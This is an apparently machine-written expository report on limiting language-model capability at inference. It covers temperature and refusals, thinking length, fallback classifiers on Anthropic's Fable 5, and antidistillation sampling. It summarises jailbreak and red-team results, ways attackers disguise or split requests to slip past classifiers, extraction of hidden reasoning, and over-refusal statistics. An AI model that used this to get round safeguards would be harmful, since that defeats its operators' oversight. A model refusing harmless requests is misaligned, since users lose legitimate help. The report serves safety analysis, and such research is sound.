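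The models had also refused some harmless prompts, so not every lost refusal was dangerous. Prompts that a model had answered harmlessly with greedy decoding led to harmful answers at temperature 2.0 only 0.7 to 1.4 percent of the time. The responses were at most 128 tokens long, so the test shows whether a model begins to answer, but not whether it could finish a long and useful answer at that temperature.

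Howard and colleagues also propose a way to keep refusals stable:

1. The program starts a response with greedy decoding and compares its opening with a list of known refusal openings.
2. If the opening continues to match, the program returns the greedy refusal.
3. If it stops matching, the program discards that text and samples a new response at the high temperature.

This method raised the share of refusals that survived at temperature 2.0 from 91.9 to 98.3 percent and added only 2 to 4 percent to the typical waiting time. With ten attempts, the share of refused prompts that received a coherent non-refusal fell to between 1.5 and 11.9 percent. An operator who used a high temperature to limit what the model can do could add this method to protect refusals, but it would not help with harmful requests that the model already answers under greedy decoding.

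### Why the first few tokens matter

Checking only the opening works because refusals usually begin with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I apologize". *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared models before and after safety training and found that the training changed the probabilities of the first few tokens much more than those of later ones. Even a model without safety training is likely to continue safely once its response begins with a refusal phrase, so safety training can achieve much of its effect just by making those phrases likely. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) describes the opening tokens as a learned shortcut that sets the direction of the rest of the response.

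If a refusal depends on a few early tokens, temperature directly affects how likely it is. Suppose a model has only two possible openings, one that leads to a refusal and one that leads to an answer. The table gives the chance of the refusal opening for two requests.

| Request | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model nearly always refuses | 100% | 99.99% | 99% | 91% |
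| The model usually answers | 0% | 16% | 30% | 40% |

A higher temperature moves the odds of an answer closer to even for both requests. The model answers the first request more often and the second less often, so the effect on total compliance depends on how many requests of each kind a test contains. This could be another reason for the low compliance at a temperature of 1.0 in Larsen's study. Much of the compliance came from borderline requests, such as those for copyrighted text, and at 1.0 a model would refuse some of the requests it always answered at temperature 0.

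Real refusals are more robust than this example suggests. Howard and colleagues examined Qwen2.5-7B on the JailbreakBench prompts. With greedy decoding, 87 of its 91 refusals of harmful prompts began with "I'm sorry, but I". At a temperature of 2, 43 percent of responses to refused prompts departed from that opening within four tokens, and about half of those no longer matched any known refusal opening. Yet 93 percent of the model's refusals on this set remained refusals at that temperature, so most of the responses that departed from the usual opening must still have been refusals.

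One reason is that the model's internal state already indicates whether it will refuse before it writes anything. Howard and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the greedy response would be a refusal. The classifiers had an AUROC between 0.992 and 0.996. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen refused prompt above a randomly chosen answered one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

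*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the model's internal signs of harm grow stronger as a harmful response gets longer, but show clearly only at certain tokens, such as the marker that opens the model's turn. Reinserting this marker partway through a response made the model more likely to refuse. So the early-token explanation describes how ordinary decoding triggers most refusals, but the model may still be able to refuse later.

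In reasoning models, the weak point is the first token of the thinking. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared three R1 reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families, measuring how strongly each model's internal activity pointed in a direction associated with refusal. This refusal signal was fairly similar in both kinds of model while they read a harmful prompt. At the first generated token, it stayed strong in the chat models but dropped sharply in the reasoning models, which usually begin with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright". The drop was much smaller in the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model than in the other two.

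Yang and colleagues tested whether the first token influences the outcome by making the models begin their thinking with a safety-related word. This cut compliance on StrongReject from 49.2 to 20.1 percent in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 37.4 to 4.5 percent in the 8-billion-parameter one.

An opening that favoured refusal also made the models refuse harmless requests more often, so part of the gain in safety came from a general increase in refusals. When the models began with a full sentence about safety, over-refusal on the XSTest set rose from 13.2 to 38.0 percent in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 5.2 to 22.4 percent in the 8-billion-parameter model.

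### Whether longer thinking protects a model

Longer thinking gives a model more opportunity both to notice that a request is harmful and to work out how to fulfil it. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) varied the amount of thinking done by two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and measured how often different attacks succeeded.

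More thinking helped most when the correct behaviour was unambiguous. In some tests, the model had to solve a mathematics problem while ignoring planted text meant to make it give a wrong answer. In another, it had to answer a question using a web page that contained hostile instructions. As thinking increased, the success rate of most of these attacks fell towards zero.

More thinking did not always make attacks less successful. When an attack tried to make the model give seven times the correct answer, it failed at very low levels of thinking, succeeded more often at somewhat higher levels, and failed again at high levels. Zaremba and colleagues believe that with very little thinking, the model could not follow the attacker's pattern. An operator who moved such a model from a high level of thinking to a moderate one could therefore make it more vulnerable.

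The results on harmful requests were mixed. One test combined 60 policy-violating requests from StrongReject with 35 known attacks and scored the model on the worst tenth of its responses to each request. On this measure, safety improved almost steadily with more thinking. In another test, an automated attacker had up to 25 attempts and could learn from its failures. It succeeded within a few attempts at every level of thinking. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, because many of the requests were for information that also has legitimate uses, and answering a milder version might not break any rule.

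They also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of thinking, without telling them which level they faced. The testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts to succeed at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. When the researchers reused successful prompts at other levels, 36 percent worked at the lowest level and 19 to 21 percent at the top three. The model was least safe at the lowest level, but beyond the third level, more thinking made little difference to reused prompts.

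Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the comparison with 12 open-weight reasoning models, using budget forcing to set thinking lengths from 100 to 16,000 tokens. Longer thinking again helped the models follow explicit rules, such as to ignore planted instructions. QwQ-32B ignored about 35 percent of these instructions with 100 thinking tokens and about 75 percent with 16,000. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed, and Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70 percent at every length.

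These figures count only the final answer. Users who can see the thinking can find harmful information there even when the model then refuses. Wu and colleagues point out that this risk grows with the length of the thinking, because every extra token is another chance to reveal something harmful. If that chance were one in 10,000 for each token, 100 tokens would reveal something harmful 1 percent of the time and 16,000 tokens 80 percent of the time. In their tests, the share of harmful requests that produced no unsafe thinking fell by 20 to 40 percent as the thinking grew longer. A limit on thinking could therefore reduce harmful output from models that show their reasoning. It would do less for models that hide it, although users can sometimes extract hidden reasoning. In a public competition, participants did so at least ten times from each of o1-preview and o1-mini, in fewer than 8,000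 attempts.

### Turning thinking off

Turning thinking off makes the R1 models less likely to comply with harmful prompts and also less capable. Chen and colleagues measured both effects before applying PreSafe. The table gives the models' accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition and the share of harmful prompts they failed to refuse.

| Model | AIME, thinking on | AIME, thinking off | StrongReject, on | StrongReject, off | WildJailbreak, on | WildJailbreak, off |
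|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, 7 billion | 50.0% | 19.3% | 70.9% | 3.1% | 79.6% | 24.8% |
| R1, 8 billion | 40.0% | 14.0% | 32.3% | 3.6% | 71.1% | 27.0% |
| R1, 14 billion | 56.7% | 21.1% | 53.7% | 0.5% | 66.8% | 14.5% |

This combination limits a model less than an operator might hope. Accuracy fell much less on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, by 7 to 12 points, so a model that did comply would still have most of its scientific knowledge. Refusal and competence can also change separately. After PreSafe training, the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of failing to refuse on StrongReject fell to 3.4 percent, while it scored 46.0 percent on AIME with thinking on.

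Shortening the thinking had a less reliable effect than turning it off. On StrongReject, harmful output fell steadily as Chen and colleagues cut the thinking limit from 1,024 tokens to fewer than ten. On WildJailbreak, it stayed high even at a limit of 32 tokens and dropped only when almost no thinking was left. A moderate limit would have reduced these models' accuracy on hard problems without making them much safer against adversarial prompts.

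In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested four open-weight reasoning models on 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones that look suspicious. They sampled 32 responses to each prompt with thinking on and 32 with it off, then compared the majority decisions. Between 70 and 97 percent of decisions stayed the same, depending on the model and the set of prompts. No model improved on both sets.

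| Model | Compliance rate | Over-refusal rate | Main effect of turning thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 6.0% | More compliance |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 21.2% | More compliance |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 38.5% | More compliance |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 44.9% | More refusal |

The table shows rates with thinking on. The first three models answered more of the harmless prompts with thinking than without it, but also more of the harmful ones. GPT-OSS-20B, from OpenAI, refused more of both. Its result fits o1's improvement with longer thinking, and may reflect how OpenAI trains its reasoning models. None of the tasks in the o1 study measured over-refusal, so some of o1's improvement might also have come from refusing more requests of every kind.

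The compliance rates are high because Ri and colleagues chose difficult prompts. Qwen3-8B complied with 11.9 percent of the plain requests in AdvBench and 91.2 percent of the prompts in FORTRESS, a set of expert-written adversarial prompts about threats to national security and public safety. This difference is far larger than any effect of temperature in Larsen's study. An operator who tested a throttle only on plain requests could therefore badly underestimate how often the model would comply with a skilled attacker.

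Thinking changed few decisions about whether to refuse because the models had largely made them before any visible thinking. Ri and colleagues trained a classifier on the models' internal activity at the first thinking token to predict whether the final response would be a refusal. Its AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95, depending on the model. A similar classifier given only the token did little better than chance, so the predictive information was in the model's internal state.

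The researchers then cut the thinking short at different points and sampled eight final responses from each. If q is the share of these responses that are refusals, they measured disagreement as

4q(1 − q)

Disagreement is 0 when all the responses agree and 1 when they split evenly. After the first fifth of the thinking, average disagreement was already below 0.2. A 95 to 5 split gives a disagreement of 0.19, so most decisions were close to settled.

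The text of the thinking often gave a different impression. In 15 to 34 percent of the traces, depending on the model, the reasoning switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. Ri and colleagues generated 100 final responses from just before each switch and 100 from just after. For 71 to 92 percent of switches, the model's refusal rate did not change significantly. The remaining switches usually moved the decision in the direction the text suggested, so thinking does occasionally change the outcome.

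Adding safety reminders to a model's thinking did not remove the trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. On Olmo-3-7B-Think, a short safety sentence at the start of the thinking cut compliance with harmful prompts from 70.6 to 30.7 percent but raised over-refusal from 21.2 to 49.1 percent. Ri and colleagues tested nine defences, six of which involved further training, and none improved both rates on any of the four models.

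Limiting the length of thinking had a similar pattern of effects to turning thinking on or off. With less thinking, GPT-OSS-20B tended to comply with more harmful requests and wrongly refuse fewer harmless ones, while the other models mostly did the opposite. Forcing the models to keep thinking past the point where they would normally stop changed little. An operator who limited thinking to weaken GPT-OSS-20B on difficult tasks would therefore also make it more likely to comply with harmful requests.

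## How developers limit ability at inference today

In June 2026, Anthropic released the same model as two products, with stricter limits for the public than for vetted users. To enforce these limits, software looks for dangerous requests and passes them to a weaker model. The limits don't rely on temperature, thinking budgets or effort levels. At first, Anthropic also weakened the public product's own answers on one subject without telling users. This is the closest publicly known case to a capability throttle.

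### One model as two products

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anyone could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5 went to members of Project Glasswing, a group of vetted organisations that defend important software. Anthropic had limited an earlier model of the same class to that group since April because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws.

Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training one model on another model's outputs). When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model at the time, answers instead. Anthropic calls this fallback.

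Anthropic gives vetted users more access, but only in the field for which it has approved them. Glasswing members use Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic also planned a programme for selected biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. For security work that could be defensive or offensive, it recommends Opus 4.8, with access through a separate verification programme.

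### How a request falls back

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for both products, describes how the cybersecurity safeguard works:

1. A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads Claude's internal activity, screens all traffic.
2. If the probe finds something suspicious, it passes the conversation to a language model trained for this purpose. The system combines the two verdicts to decide whether to block.

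The next step depends on the product. In Anthropic's apps, the latest Opus model responds, and the app tells the user which model answered. In the API, the server blocks the request by default and returns a reason, but developers can turn on automatic fallback.

At launch, Anthropic reported that less than 5 percent of sessions involved a fallback, and that Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 in the other sessions. The share can be much higher in technical work. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks meant to represent real coding work, 20.9 percent of Fable 5's attempts fell back. Fable 5 scored 84.3 percent, compared with 88.0 percent for Mythos 5 and 82.7 percent for Opus 4.8. The safeguards therefore erased about 70 percent of the underlying model's lead over Opus 4.8.

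Most requests that a cautious classifier flags are harmless, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose 100 out of a million requests are dangerous, and the classifier flags 99 percent of those and 3 percent of the harmless ones. It then flags 99 dangerous requests and about 30,000 harmless ones. With fallback, these errors harm users less than refusals would, because the users still get an answer from a capable model.

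Anthropic made the biology safeguard especially broad, so most requests about biology and chemistry fell back. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the safeguard the day after launch. By the time the article appeared, Fable 5 answered the question normally.

### How much ability fallback removes

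Anthropic tested Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks, and the difference between their results directly measures how much ability fallback removes. In the table, the Mythos 5 results show what the model behind Fable 5 can do without safeguards, and the Opus 4.8 results show what ability remains when a flagged request falls back to that model.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Turning known Firefox crashes into a working attack | 88.4% | 8.8% |
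| ExploitBench: average steps reached, out of 16, in attacking Chrome's JavaScript engine | 10.75 | 5.56 |
| Finding a flaw in open-source software and using it to write to memory, or better | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| CyberGym: reproducing a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

The reduction depends heavily on the task. Fallback cuts success on the Firefox test by a factor of ten but lowers the CyberGym score by less than six points. Still, Anthropic could measure each difference before launch, and it had already tested Opus 4.8 and released it to the public.

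Changing the strong model's decoding settings would not make it equivalent to Opus 4.8, even if the two had the same single-attempt accuracy. Suppose a strong model can always do 80 out of 100 tasks and a weak one can always do 40. If an operator raises the strong model's temperature until half of its attempts turn into gibberish, both complete 40 tasks in one attempt. With five attempts per task and a verifier, the strong model completes about 78 tasks, because the failures caused by temperature are random and another attempt can succeed. The weak model still completes 40 because it lacks the skill to do the rest.

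Real weak models also gain from retries, so a persistent user could get more from Opus 4.8 than the table shows. If every attempt in the Firefox test had the same 8.8 percent chance of success, 33 attempts would give a 95 percent chance of at least one working attack. The true number would vary because some crashes are easier to exploit than others.

Fallback doesn't seem to make harmful answers more common. Anthropic gave the models single harmful requests in seven languages, covering 16 areas of its usage policy. Without added instructions, Opus 4.8 responded harmlessly to 97.5 percent of them and Mythos 5 to 97.1 percent. Opus 4.8 refused more harmless requests, 0.35 percent compared with 0.03 percent for Mythos 5.

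### Whether attackers can avoid detection

Fallback limits only the requests that the classifiers flag. On ExploitBench, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. The benchmark's requests are openly about attacking software, so the rate may be lower for a real attacker, who would try to disguise their requests.

Longer attacks are easier to detect because each turn gives the classifier another chance to catch them. If it misses 20 percent of dangerous turns, and the misses are independent, an attack with ten dangerous turns goes unnoticed only about once in ten million tries. Real misses aren't independent, since a disguise that works once may keep working.

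The UK AI Security Institute's first results fit this pattern. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete long ones. Their tests were still running at launch.

A public competition offered rewards for jailbreaking Opus 4.8 with a similar set of safeguards. In about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours of work, nobody found a universal jailbreak that unlocked most hacking tasks, though two attempts succeeded on individual tasks. Participants couldn't automate attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block, as a real attacker might.

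Anthropic's automated attacker could rewind and had up to 400 turns per task. It completed 5 percent of a set of mostly simple hacking tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57 percent with Opus 4.8 under its usual safeguards. Fallback can keep the public from using Fable 5's additional ability, but not the ability Opus 4.8 already provides, because anyone can use Opus 4.8 directly.

Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak, so it aims to make them take enough time and resources that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely. It keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. This could help catch a user who splits a dangerous task into requests that each look harmless.

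### The June suspension and later changes

On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both products. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed the safeguards. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

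Anthropic then tested whether weaker models could do the same. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The bypass defeated the classifier but gave users nothing they couldn't get from another model. Anthropic has proposed rating the severity of a jailbreak partly by how much it lets a user do that existing tools don't.

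Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that a disguised harmful request has to look clearly safe to get through. It calls this a safety margin.

The current generation also comes as a pair, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. The ability available after fallback probably won't stay fixed. At launch, Anthropic's rule was that its apps would fall back to the most recent Opus model, and it has since released Claude Opus 5 and 5.5. Under that rule, each better Opus model gives the public more capable answers on flagged subjects.

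### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI offers GPT-6 models at different levels of ability and price. GPT-6 Astra is the most capable, and GPT-6.1 Sol comes close to it at a lower cost. GPT-6.1 Terra is faster and suits visual work, while GPT-6 Luna is the cheapest and suits large numbers of simple tasks. Developers choose a model by naming it in a request, and they can change the reasoning effort during a conversation.

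These tiers help customers control their costs, but they don't restrict a determined person who can pay for Astra. OpenAI relies on other safeguards to restrict such a person, including the protections against hacking that were off during the Zero Energy tests. It also monitors Astra for misalignment, which is when the model itself behaves in ways it shouldn't. This monitoring runs separately from the model's work and can raise an alert, but it doesn't make the model less capable.

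### The hidden safeguard on AI development

Fable 5 launched with a fourth safeguard, which covered the development of frontier language models. Anthropic has since rewritten the system card's description of this safeguard, but Willison (2026), a programmer, quoted the original on his blog the day after launch. It described measures to "limit Claude's effectiveness" on requests about topics such as building training systems or designing AI chips. The measures would be invisible to users, and Fable 5 would not fall back to another model.

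The original passage named three possible techniques:

- **Prompt modification** changes the text the model receives, as Anthropic's effort setting does.
- **Steering vectors** change the model's internal activity as it runs. If h is that activity at some point in the network, the program replaces it with h + αv, where v is a direction associated with some behaviour and α sets the strength.
- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** trains a small number of parameters, often added alongside the original weights, and so can change the model's behaviour cheaply.

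Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

Press accounts disagree about what the safeguard did. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Fable 5 would quietly default to a less capable model, but the original wording rules this out. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) correctly describes Fable 5 itself giving a deliberately weakened answer. The revised system card still calls the first version of the safeguard "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities".

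The hidden safeguard had most features of a throttle, since the operator controlled it, applied it to individual requests, and used it to make a strong model less useful. But the original passage includes no measure of how much weaker the answers would be, so outsiders couldn't tell how large the reduction was or whether it was consistent across tasks.

The right strength for the safeguard seems to have been hard to find. Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of apparent distress in the model. The version it launched did not increase those signs.

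### Why Anthropic hid it, and why it stopped

Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that it also cited national security, because a rival country could use Claude to improve its own AI chips.

Anthropic said it hid the safeguard so that it could release it quickly and target it more narrowly, with very few false positives (statement quoted in Willison, 2026). People can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until the warning disappears, so a visible safeguard must be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard gives them no warning to test against.

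Critics objected to both the restriction and the secrecy. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast.ai, argued that Anthropic would increase its lead by using its best model for its own frontier research while holding others back. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, objected that his access to the best models could get worse without his knowing. Others worried that academics could no longer benchmark the model or use it for public-interest research.

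Hiding the limit also makes the classifier's errors harder to correct. A researcher whose harmless request triggers a visible fallback can complain or use another model, but one who gets a quietly weakened answer may trust it. The developer then receives fewer complaints that could help improve the classifier.

Independent testers would struggle to detect such a limit. Suppose it lowers a model's success rate on some kind of task from 60 to 50 percent. A tester would need to run about 380 tasks with the limit and 380 without it to have an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. This requires access to the model without the limit, which the developer may not offer. A tester who had only the limited model would probably conclude that it was mediocre at those tasks.

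Secrecy might also offer little lasting protection. A well-funded group could compare Fable 5's answers with those of other models, look for tasks it did surprisingly badly on, and then reword or split up those requests. But this would take more work than responding to a visible warning, especially for a group that had never seen the model's full ability.

Anthropic reversed the policy the day after launch. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests about frontier model development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 or, in the API, return a reason for the refusal. It also warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

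### Antidistillation sampling

Some decoding methods aim to limit what others can learn from a model's output, rather than how useful it is to readers. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) changes token probabilities so that the reasoning of the original model, called the teacher, becomes poor training data for a model trained on it, called the student.

The operator usually doesn't know which student a copier will train, so the method uses a small substitute called a proxy:

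1. The program calculates g, the direction in which small changes to the proxy's weights would most increase its errors on a chosen task.
2. It saves a second copy of the proxy with its weights shifted slightly in that direction.
3. For every new token, it runs both copies on the text so far and compares their probabilities.
4. It gives a bonus to tokens that the damaged copy finds more likely, and a penalty to those it finds less likely.

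The teacher then samples token i with a probability proportional to

exp(log p_i / T + λΔ_i)

where

Δ_i = [log q_i(θ + εg) − log q_i(θ)] / ε

Here p_i is the teacher's original probability, T is the temperature, and q_i(θ) is the probability from a proxy with weights θ. The number ε sets the size of the shift, and λ sets the strength of the method. When λ is zero, the method is ordinary temperature sampling.

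If a token becomes more likely when the proxy gets worse, training the proxy on that token tends to make the proxy worse. For a tiny training step, the two effects are proportional. The program can therefore find the harmful tokens just by running two copies of a small model, instead of training the proxy on every possible token.

At moderate strength, the method mostly shifts probability among tokens that were already plausible. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 60 percent and about 40 percent at a temperature of 1. If λΔ is 0 for the first and 1 for the second, the second rises to 64 percent. A nonsense token with a probability of one in a million and the same λΔ as the second rises only to about 1.6 in a million.

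Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model as the teacher, a Qwen model as the proxy and a Llama model as the student. They compared it with raising the temperature, which also makes the teacher's output worse to learn from. To push the student's accuracy below what it was before training on the teacher's output, they had to raise the temperature until the teacher's accuracy fell to about 20 percent. With antidistillation sampling, the teacher still scored about 70 percent.

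Their sample outputs on grade-school mathematics problems also show how quickly both controls reduce the teacher's accuracy.

| Control | Lower setting | Middle setting | Higher setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 80.5% at 1.78 | 69.9% at 1.90 | 27.9% at 2.26 |
| Antidistillation strength, λ | 82.0% at 0.00248 | 70.8% at 0.00357 | 28.4% at 0.00650 |

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) similarly found that when the teacher's accuracy fell by about 20 percent, antidistillation sampling cut the student's accuracy by about 40 percent, while a higher temperature reduced it only slightly.

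Accuracy alone doesn't show how much worse the output gets for ordinary users. In one sample output, at the setting that left the teacher with 70.8 percent accuracy, the teacher's reasoning about a painter's sales drifted into nonsense about "fiber" and a data protocol before it gave the right answer. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that tests of such defences should also measure whether the reasoning is fluent and usable.

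The protection may not last either. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that protection at low and moderate strengths largely disappeared once the student had further training.

Antidistillation sampling shows that an operator can aim a decoding method at a particular use much more precisely than temperature allows. But it wouldn't stop someone from using a dangerous answer directly, because the output is meant to stay correct even though it makes poor training data.

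### Comparing the methods

The table compares fallback with hidden weakening, quotas and decoding settings on the five tests for a throttle.

| Test | Fallback | Hidden weakening | Quotas and spending caps | Decoding settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone | Yes, if the second model is weaker at every relevant task | Unknown | Yes | Thinking limits are when users can choose less; temperature is not |
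| Predictable | Ability after fallback is measurable; detection is less certain | No published measurements | Partly, but prices and models change quickly | Poorly, across models and lengths of task |
| Survives adaptation | While classifiers catch disguised requests | Possibly, while users don't notice | If the operator can link a user's accounts | Poorly, where users can retry and check |
| Does not raise harmful output | No sign of a rise in Anthropic's tests | Unknown | No direct effect on refusals | Can raise or lower it |
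| User cannot change it | Yes | Yes | Yes, for each account | Yes for temperature on the newest closed models; no for effort |

A quota or a decoding setting can apply to every request, so it doesn't depend on detecting the dangerous ones. However, it then also limits people with harmless requests.

An operator could instead apply a decoding setting only to flagged requests, but this would need the same classifiers as falling back to a weaker model and would miss the same disguised requests. For requests the classifiers flagged, the weaker model would also be the better choice, because the operator knows its ability and users can't recover the stronger model's ability by retrying. A decoding setting would mainly be useful if the operator had no suitable weaker model or needed a temporary limit until one was ready.
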